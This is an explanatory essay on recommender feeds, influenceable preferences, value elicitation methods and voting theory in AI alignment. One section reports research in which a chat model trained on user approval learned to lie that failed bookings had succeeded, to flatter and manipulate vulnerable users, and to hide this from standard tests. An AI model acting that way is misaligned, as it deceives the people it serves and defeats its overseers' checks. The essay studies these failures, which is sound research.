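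Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about the other side. Readers felt more of every emotion measured with the engagement feed, including both happiness and anger. The researchers had predicted more happiness but less anger.

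Participants wanted to see the engagement feed's tweets only slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement feed kept people on the site for longer, so the additional time was a poor guide to what they said they wanted. The result for political tweets is the clearest evidence of a conflict, but both differences are small and don't show that the algorithm failed to reflect users' wishes altogether.

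Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed of the ten tweets each person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but hostility fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed included fewer tweets from political opponents. Asking people what they want can therefore correct one problem with engagement and introduce another, because each reader's answers leave out the effects on everyone else. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side. Ties were probably common, because people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

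The simulation chose from about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. A platform could choose from a far larger pool, which might include more civil posts from political opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed was not a neutral baseline, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

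### Feeds with other goals

Researchers can test a different ranking without a platform's permission by using a browser extension that reorders posts as they load. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X (formerly Twitter) in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025. For a week, they showed some people more posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, and others fewer. Researchers usually measure such hostility by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party, from 0 to 100, and taking the gap between the two answers. The experiment shifted this gap by about two points.

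*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. It compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives. Two of the alternatives moved constructive posts up the feed, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The others added reliable news, posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, or political posts that a language model expected both sides to value.

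On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 points a year in the United States over four decades. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, so X's own ranking apparently wasn't the best for holding attention. People reported somewhat worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes.

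The fall in polarization is small and only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. It was also one of ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Chance is a less likely explanation because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and the effect is similar in size to Piccardi's. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. The experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

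The researchers and a panel of judges chose these goals, so the experiment shows what a feed can do to people but not which feed they would choose. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) let users choose. A language model labelled each post with the values it expressed, using a 19-value version of Schwartz's list, and users set the weight of each value. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the resulting feed from X's usual one, although this became harder when they combined several values. The two orderings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean identical. *Alexandria* (2025) offers a similar control with 78 values, and its first study interviewed 12 people who had used it. The two experiments tested whether people could recognise their feed, and it would take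 a longer trial to establish whether they were better off with it.

None of this shows whether a feed has a lasting effect on its users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched to the algorithm used X more, adopted more conservative views on some issues and followed more conservative activists. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people who were used to it. One likely reason is that they kept following the accounts it had led them to, so posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no political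 effect from turning the algorithm off, but they couldn't show how it had affected people when they first joined.

### When the ratings themselves move

If a system can change people's preferences, "satisfy their preferences" is no longer a clear instruction. Suppose Hannah currently rates calm posts 6 and heated posts 5. A week of heated posts would change her ratings to 4 for calm and 9 for heated, while a week of calm posts would leave them as they are. Two correct calculations from Hannah's own ratings then give different answers. A calm week is better by her current ratings, 6 to 5, but a heated week is better by the ratings each week would lead to, 9 to 6.

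*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses such cases by replacing the single reward function, R, with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions affect both the outside world and the person's next θ. In the paper's terms, a system *influences* someone if her reward functions develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

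They compare eight standards a designer might adopt. The table applies them to Hannah, on the assumption that she would see calm posts if the system did nothing.

| Standard | Ratings that count | Choice for Hannah | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has at each moment | Heated, when planning two or more weeks ahead | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Heated | Ignores her earlier objections |
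| Initial | Those she starts with | Calm | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Natural shift | Those she would have had without the system | Calm | Can't help her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their development alone | Calm | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | Calm | Overlooks later harm |
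| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set she could come to have | Calm | A single objection blocks a change |

The real-time standard judges each week by what Hannah wants that week, which seems natural. Over two weeks, calm posts score 6 + 6 = 12. Heated posts score 5 in the first week, while she still has her old ratings, and 9 in the second, totalling 14. The system therefore chooses heated posts, accepting a slightly lower score at first to change Hannah into someone who will give higher scores later. Carroll and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad conditions, this standard always favours changing someone if the changed person would give a higher average reward and the system plans far enough ahead.

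According to the paper, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to this standard because they add up clicks as users make them. RLHF for chatbots is closer to the final standard because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, and the paper also lists RLHF as an example of the myopic standard.

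Planning only one step ahead removes a system's reason to accept a loss now for a gain later, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. For example, a misleading headline gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less later. A system that plans one step ahead will choose that headline every time, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

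The stricter standards would protect Hannah from the heated week, but they can also work against people. If she had started with ratings of 4 and 9, a system following the initial standard would keep showing her heated posts and try to win her back if she lost interest. The initial standard doesn't rule out influence either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

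Now suppose the calm posts are familiar pop songs and the heated ones are jazz, with the same ratings as before. A week of jazz would turn Hannah into someone who loves it, and many people would be glad of such a change. But every standard in the table that forbids the heated posts also forbids the jazz, unless a designer chooses different privileged ratings for the two cases. The ratings don't record how a change came about, or whether the person wanted to change. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that they could reverse the intuitive judgement about one of their examples by changing the story and leaving the mathematics alone.

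The examples are tiny and show that each standard can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the system can predict exactly how a person's ratings will change. A real system would have to estimate this, which is a further difficulty, and each standard could still fail even if the estimate were perfect.

### Models trained on users' approval

Chatbot companies have reason to train on their users' reactions as well as on paid raters' judgements, because users' ratings are free, plentiful and personal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could go wrong if a model learned to win approval by any means that worked, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small chat model that had already been through safety training, used other language models to play its users, and repeatedly trained the chat model on the conversations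 that these simulated users rated especially well or badly.

In four settings, including travel booking and conversations about personal problems, the model learned within a few rounds to please people in harmful ways. It supported bad decisions when users wanted it to. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see them. In one test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their background and behaved properly with everyone else. A paid rater is harder to exploit in this way, since the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

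The usual safeguards worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failures and began to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, because the model misbehaved only in particular circumstances.

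Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they call one of the four unrealistic. In the main experiments, the descriptions of vulnerable users also hinted that they were easily influenced, although results were similar in a further check without such an explicit hint. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real people. They also aren't fully independent of the theory, because Micah Carroll was a lead author of both papers.

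There is some similar evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which RLHF made models better at persuading human evaluators that wrong answers were right. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, flattered people so openly that they noticed within days. A model that misled only a few susceptible users would be much harder to catch, and the profiles and memories that personalise an assistant could give it the cues to identify those users. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the GPT-4o update did this.

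### Which changes are legitimate?

People use systems such as tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change, so these systems can't avoid all influence. Their designers therefore need a test that separates welcome influence from manipulation. Whether the person endorses the change afterwards is an unreliable test, because the influence may have produced the endorsement. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for fast food. Instead, the assistant soothes her worries, because this satisfies her more than constant reminders about her diet. She ends up eating badly, feels content and approves of what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

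Endorsement *on reflection* is a stricter test, because the woman would have to learn how the assistant had changed her, consult information it hadn't selected, and take time to think. If she found out that it had played down the risks to keep her happy, she might well withdraw her approval. But reflection gives less protection when the influence has changed what a person believes. Someone whom a feed has turned into a conspiracy theorist may read a full account of how it happened and conclude that the feed showed him the truth. A break from the system won't necessarily restore his earlier judgement, since seven weeks without X's algorithm made little difference to people who were used to it.

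A system could also ask for consent in advance. Hannah might say that she would like to learn to enjoy jazz and would hate to become someone who enjoys heated arguments. Her answer would separate the two cases that the ratings couldn't. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions evaluate changes in their own preferences. But people can't always foresee what a change will be like, as the unhappy poet shows. They may also resist changes that they later have good reason to value, such as losing a prejudice.

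Requiring approval both before and after would be safer than either test alone. This requirement is close to the standard of unambiguous improvement and, like that standard, may leave no option but to do nothing. A designer could instead use the person's "laundered" preferences, with errors and biases removed, as the standard, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as an error.

It may help to look at how a change happens as well as who approves of it. Lying to a traveller about a booking is wrong however satisfied she feels, and we can know that without comparing her earlier and later preferences. A designer could require a system not to deceive people, to tell them what it is trying to change, and to let them stop. Hannah's jazz could easily meet these requirements. The heated posts are harder to judge, because even if every post is honest, the feed could give her a false picture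 of her opponents by showing only the angriest.

No single test handles all of these cases, but each detects some kinds of manipulation that the others miss. Hannah's platform could ask whether she wants more heated posts before it shows them, explain why it is asking, and ask again after she has spent time away from them. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often help each other acceptably without settling which of a person's changing preferences should count. If a system has no course of action that a person's present and possible future selves would all accept, they suggest considering whether anyone should build it.

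## How can people be helped to say what they value?

Asking Hannah whether she wants to become someone who enjoys heated arguments is useful only if she can give a considered answer. People often can't, at least at first. Suppose a care home plans to put AI sensors in its bedrooms to detect falls, and the manager asks residents what matters to them. Grace, who is 84, says "safety first". From this slogan, the manager can't tell whether the sensor should report to Grace's daughter what time Grace goes to bed, a question Grace has never considered. If the manager had asked how she felt about being watched in her room, she might have said that privacy came first.

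Liscio and colleagues warn that questionnaires about values often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match what people do. Many people can express their values only when they consider a concrete situation. Even on a technical matter, people may state rules they don't hold. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) describe a participant who wrote that a valid email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

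Researchers have developed several methods to get better answers.

| Method | What it asks people | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Value sensitive design | How could this system help or harm you, and what matters to you about that? | Norms and design requirements |
| Questions from a language model | Whatever the model expects to be informative | A transcript from which a model predicts the person's judgements |
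| Choices with reasons | Which options do you support, and why? | A ranking of values for each person |
| Moral graph elicitation | What do you pay attention to in choices like this, and which of two values is wiser? | Descriptions of values, and a graph that links them |

### From values to design requirements

Batya Friedman first proposed *value sensitive design*, which brings human values into the design of a technology from the beginning. It is still used for AI. For example, *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) draws on it to examine how AI might help or hinder people who pray.

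Designers begin with a value, a technology or a setting. According to *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (2020), they then identify the stakeholders, list the benefits and harms for each group, and match these to values, which reveals possible conflicts. *Direct* stakeholders use the system or its output. In the care home, they include the care workers who answer the alarms and Grace, who can cancel a false alarm. *Indirect* stakeholders are affected by the system without using it, such as a friend whose visits the sensor detects.

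Part of this work is conceptual, such as asking which values, and whose, the design should support (*Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, 2019). Another part is empirical. Designers interview or observe stakeholders to learn how they understand those values in their own setting, sometimes using photographs or videos of the situation to make the questions less abstract.

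They then have to turn a word like "privacy" into something an engineer can build. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) describes a *values hierarchy*, with the value at the top, the norms stakeholders derive from it in the middle, and the design requirements at the bottom. For Grace, privacy might mean that nobody should see into her bedroom without her agreement, and that her family should learn only what she chooses to tell them. Engineers could meet the first norm with a sensor that detects movement but records no images. They could meet the second by keeping all reports to relatives off until she turns them on.

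*Responsible Autonomy* (2017) describes the links in such a hierarchy as "for the sake of" relations. The requirement that the sensor have no camera is there for the sake of the norm about Grace's bedroom, and that norm is there for the sake of privacy. Anyone who dislikes a requirement can see which value it serves and suggest another way to serve it. If the care workers objected that they need a camera to see whether Grace is conscious, the hierarchy would show a conflict between privacy and safety.

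Some researchers write these links in formal logic, with statements such as "telling Grace's daughter her bedtime without permission counts as a breach of privacy". Software can then check continually whether the system meets its requirements. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) points out that these checks cover only what engineers can measure. For example, the sensor could pass every test even if the care workers came to rely on it and stopped looking in on Grace for a chat.

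The choice of stakeholders is also open to question. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) notes that, in theory, everyone on Earth could count as an indirect stakeholder. Researchers have therefore narrowed the term to people whom a technology affects significantly, but they still decide who those people are. Nothing in the method would make the care home's designers think of the night cleaners, for example. The paper warns that unexamined intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to already marginalised communities.

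Value sensitive design needs people to run the interviews. A care home could interview all forty of its residents this way, but a company whose assistant has millions of users can't interview them all. A language model can question any number of users at once.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

Li and colleagues call their approach *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. An older technique, *active learning*, also adapts its questions to earlier answers, but it usually picks examples from a fixed pool and asks the person only to label them. With GATE, a language model writes the questions, and people can answer in their own words. They tried three kinds of question: invented examples for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open-ended questions.

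They describe the goal as minimising

α × (the person's effort) + β × (the difference between the system's predictions and her judgements)

where α and β determine how much accuracy is worth an extra minute of her time.

To generate each new question, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and told it to write a question that was informative but easy to answer. GPT-4 didn't calculate which question would most reduce its uncertainty about the person, as some forms of active learning do. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that the usefulness of such calculations depends on what the designers assume about people's moral preferences and on how much people's answers vary.

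In the experiment, 388 people each spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences in online articles, what makes an email address valid, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some answered GPT-4's questions, and others wrote a paragraph about their views, which GPT-4 used as a prompt. Another group, which covered only articles, labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers. If it gave a probability of 0.8 that someone would say yes, it scored 0.8 for a yes and 0.2 for a no.

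GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for the moral subject, where each method had only 20–30 participants. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person, perhaps because people stated rules they didn't follow.

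Questions may help by raising cases that few people would think of when writing a paragraph about their views. In one conversation about the ethics of theft, GPT-4 asked a participant whether it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread they could afford if the shop was closed. The participant said no, because the thief would have to damage the shop.

Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's views. The share of people who said yes to each test case was similar whether they had answered questions or written a paragraph. This is mildly reassuring, but changes in opposite directions would cancel out, and a five-minute conversation about stealing bread gives little opportunity to influence anyone. The researchers also tried using GPT-4 to simulate the participants, which worked fairly well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements. Developers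 who did the same would still have needed to ask real people about ethics.

GATE produces predictions, which may be enough for an assistant that filters articles. The predictions don't show which values explain someone's answers, although the transcript may contain clues.

### When choices and reasons conflict

Another approach is to ask people to make a choice and explain it. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policy options, which officials had developed with 45 citizens. They could then write a reason for each option they supported, and 876 gave at least one reason.

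Suppose a resident, Pieter, gives most of his points to subsidies for solar panels. Experts have linked this option to sustainability, so his choice suggests he values sustainability highly. But the only reason he gives is that panels would cut his bills, which suggests he cares more about cost.

In such cases, Liscio and colleagues give priority to the reason. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as relevant when deciding what to do. If Pieter's values guided his decision, they should therefore appear in his explanation. They compared five methods of estimating values, using choices, reasons, or both. Dealing explicitly with the conflicts brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators, though Pieter himself might not agree with the evaluators.

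A conflict may mean that the language software misread Pieter's reason, in which case he can correct it. It may also mean that he doesn't see the subsidy as a matter of sustainability, or that he values something he doesn't act on. An AI agent could then help him think it over, and he could change his points or add another reason.

Many people won't have time for this, so Liscio and colleagues propose starting with those whose choices and reasons differ most in the values they point to. To test this order, they retrained the software on existing labels for the selected people's reasons. The order worked about as well as standard ways of selecting examples. They didn't go back to the participants for the test, so it can't show whether a conversation would have helped Pieter understand his own priorities.

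A more basic objection is that people's explanations of their moral choices may not reveal what moved them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people make these choices by intuition rather than by reasoning. Liscio and colleagues answer that they focus on deliberation because it supports public participation and makes it more legitimate, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. I find this convincing for a consultation, where officials need reasons they can defend in public, but less so for a personal assistant, because Pieter may give the reason he thinks will sound sensible.

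### From a slogan to a values card

*Moral graph elicitation* is the most ambitious of these methods because it tries both to record people's values in detail and to work out how they fit together. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, by the method's inventors, reports a trial with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT and considered how it should respond. In the first, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion; in the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework; and in the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

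A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant to find out what she pays attention to when she makes choices of this kind. If she replied with a rule, it could ask what the rule protects. It could also ask about a time when she had lived by the value or, if she couldn't think of one, about somebody she admired. It then wrote a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of what she pays attention to.

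The list is meant to separate values that share a name. The researchers give three cards that people might all call "honesty". One is about matching claims to evidence, another about choosing words the listener won't misunderstand, and the third about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

The paper includes a complete interview about the abortion question. The researchers' software had rated this participant's opening answer as the most ideological. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby had a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot replied that she seemed to see life as sacred, and asked about a decision of her own. She answered with the commandment "Thou shalt not kill".

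When the chatbot asked again, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant. She was a Christian at the time, but would have had an abortion because she was at college and more concerned about herself. Since then, her faith had matured and she had changed her mind. Looking back, she noticed how scared she had been and how little she had thought about the consequences. She now tried to consider other people's feelings and looked to the Bible for guidance.

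The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which contains an instruction for ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. The card's list covers situations where those beliefs guide the user's decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them.

She approved the card, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, but she still refused. It then asked her to think only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview, and the card doesn't mention her condition.

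### Which value is wiser?

The cards don't indicate what to do when they conflict, so the researchers also asked participants to compare them. They call one value *wiser* than another in a particular context if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second there. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters.

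It is hard to judge in the abstract whether one value is wiser than another, so the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one, the narrator believed that discipline was the key to success but felt exhausted and uninspired. After talking with a friend about astronomy, she spent hours reading about it without having to force herself, and concluded that curiosity was a better route to achievement. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context, here "when motivation is an issue".

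Participants did not see either encouraging curiosity or creating a healthy family environment as a better way to pursue the other's aim. Someone who moved from one to the other would be changing her focus.

The resulting *moral graph* had 85 cards and 100 arrows. To find the best card for each context, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages. A card gains weight from each arrow that points to it, and more if the arrow comes from a card with a lot of weight.

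Suppose participants judge card A to be wiser than B, C and E, and judge D to be wiser than A. If the researchers counted the arrows pointing to each card, A would beat D by three to one. With PageRank's usual settings, B, C and E each have a basic weight of 0.15, and every card passes on 85% of its weight. A has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53, and D has 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60. D wins, although nobody compared it with B, C or E. This is reasonable only if a card judged wiser than A is also wiser than the cards A beat. The researchers say this seemed to hold for one step but needs more study.

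To use the graph, an assistant would work out the context of a message, such as "when advising someone in distress", and look up the highest-ranked card for that context. If a user who had asked for advice began to panic, the context would change and another card might apply. The researchers demonstrated this by putting cards in GPT-4's prompt. They hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't say whether users would prefer the resulting model.

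### Did the process represent people or steer them?

About 97% of participants ended up with a card, usually after some 15 minutes, and 89% felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. On every relevant survey question, the process scored higher than two consultations in which people submitted comments and voted on them. People whose first answers were slogans felt as well represented as everyone else.

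Participants gave these opinions just after the process, in a survey by the people who designed it. They may have liked talking to a patient interviewer regardless of what it wrote down. The woman in the published interview gave her approval even though what she said was poorly recorded. Her opening answer was about killing a child with a soul, but the card doesn't mention the child. Some of the chatbot's questions were leading, such as whether consulting the Bible made her feel more aligned with her values. Its assurance about how ChatGPT would use the card was also misleading, because the study was meant to combine everyone's cards into a shared guide.

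The format also influenced the outcome, because a list of things to attend to has no natural place for an absolute prohibition. The researchers see this as an advantage because it gets past slogans to something more personal. But some people hold a rule because they think it is binding, whatever else they might attend to, and for them the rule may be the value. The highest-ranked card in the religious part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", was even further from the participant's first answer. Under this card, ChatGPT would consider the user's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience.

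The stories may steer people too. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by showing another group a story in which someone worn out by chasing her curiosity discovers discipline. If most of that group also said she had become wiser, the arrows would mainly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

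The researchers hoped that relevant experience would rise to the top of the graph without anyone having to choose experts, but their result is less impressive than it first appears. In 60 conversations, the participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common card among these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", did rise in the PageRank scores as more people took part. But only 22% of the conversations, or about 13, led to that card, so most of the women with this experience expressed something else.

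The researchers also showed participants cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could equally mean that many cards are agreeable enough to fit almost anything, which would be a problem for a method meant to give specific guidance.

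Moral graph elicitation still records much more than a vote does. Anyone can also inspect the interviews behind a card, so readers can see the faults in the published interview. A better version could let participants write conditions and prohibitions on their cards, and have a second interviewer, human or machine, check each card against the transcript.

### Would people give the same answer next week?

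All these methods would usually involve questioning each person only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether that is enough. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their details in a different order. The analysis covers the participants who answered at least half the questions, 19 of the 30 recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 for the second.

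When almost everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, each person gave the same answer about 99% of the time when asked again. In one of the controversial pairs, patient A would gain ten years of life, had been waiting for five years and had an elderly dependant. Patient B would gain twenty years, had been waiting for three and had no dependants. Participants chose A 53% of the time, and on average each person departed from their usual answer in about 14% of repetitions. Across all the controversial pairs, the figure was between 10% and 14%, although the paper's abstract gives 10–18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

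Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair above, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years gained and time spent waiting, and used these weights to score the patients. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close, which suggests that they found those decisions difficult.

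The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The true difference between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others is probably larger than seven points, because the models of different people drew on all their sessions, whereas each single-session model had at most 60 answers to learn from and was therefore less accurate. Even when a fixed set of rules generated the answers, single-session models agreed only 89% of the time.

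The samples were small and mostly American, and no participant had a personal stake in the decision. Doctors or kidney patients might be either more or less consistent. Results might also differ for other moral questions, although Boerstler and colleagues cite a study in which 8–20% of participants changed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

This instability is a problem for any method that tries to ask the most informative questions. To learn how someone weighs two considerations against each other, a system has to ask about cases where the two are nearly balanced, which is where her answers are most likely to change. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. They also suggest modelling indecision directly instead of forcing a choice.

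An unstable answer can be useful information. If Grace says on Monday that she wants a camera in her room and objects to it on Thursday, the manager has learned that safety and privacy are almost evenly balanced for her. A camera with a shutter she controls would suit her better than a permanent decision based on either answer.

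## What can be done when stakeholders disagree?

A camera with a shutter might suit Grace, but other people also have a stake in what the care home installs. Her daughter wants to know at once if Grace falls, and the care workers want a device that doesn't keep raising false alarms. The manager has to decide whose values count and, separately, how to combine them. A vote among relatives and staff, even a fair one, would still leave out the residents.

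### Whose values count?

Developers have mostly collected judgements from whoever they could easily hire. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that AI projects have found raters through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggest asking everyone the system will affect or, if that is too many people, a representative sample. Researchers already have methods for picking citizens' assemblies that match a whole population. Stakeholders could also elect representatives, or pass their vote to someone they trust. Someone would have to speak for those who can't take part, such as small children, animals and residents with advanced dementia.

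A language model has a very long list of stakeholders. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the workers who label data, people whose writing was used for training without their knowledge, developers and users. Indirect stakeholders add many more. When a doctor uses a model to write clinical notes, for example, it affects her patients, their families and their insurers. Ziems and colleagues suggest asking who has little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed, but they offer no formula for deciding whom to leave out.

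LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that agreement gets harder as a group grows, because its members have fewer preferences in common. Eventually they share only abstractions such as justice and welfare, which are too vague to build into a system. LaCroix expects the worst failures where the people who make, sell or use a system are not the people it affects. In predictive policing, for example, the software learns from past arrests and sends officers back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, where the residents have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

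### How a majority can go in circles

Suppose the care home settles on ten residents, ten relatives and ten care workers, and everyone within a group has the same ranking.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | No device | Motion sensor | Camera |
| Relatives | Motion sensor | Camera | No device |
| Care workers | Camera | No device | Motion sensor |

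The residents want privacy. The relatives want some protection, preferably the less intrusive kind. The care workers want to see whether someone is hurt, and would rather have no device than a sensor that goes off whenever a resident turns over.

Of the thirty voters, twenty prefer no device to the sensor, twenty prefer the sensor to the camera, and twenty prefer the camera to no device. Whatever the manager chooses, two-thirds of the voters would rather have something else. She can also get any result she likes by holding two votes and choosing their order. If she starts with no device against the sensor, no device wins and then loses to the camera. If she starts with the sensor against the camera, the sensor wins and then loses to no device. A reward model fitted to these choices would score the three options equally, just as it would if the voters had no preference among them.

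The result also depends on who votes. If all forty residents voted and shared this ranking, "no device" would beat both alternatives, so there would be no cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids all such trouble. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. Arrow added two conditions that sound modest. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too, and the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet all these requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

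The usual way out is to relax the last condition, which makes many rules available. They don't always agree, however. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant run-off eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The three majorities form a cycle, and the "ranked pairs" method ignores the narrowest, which is A's victory over B, so B wins.

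Collective decisions can still be meaningful. For instance, all three rules would pick an option that everyone ranked first. The theorem also applies only to rankings, so anyone who could measure on a common scale how strongly people cared about each option could avoid it by adding up those measurements.

### What developers can take from voting theory

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that developers who pool everyone's ratings in one reward model are already using a voting rule, the Borda count. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes conditions under which common training methods provably violate standard requirements for voting rules.

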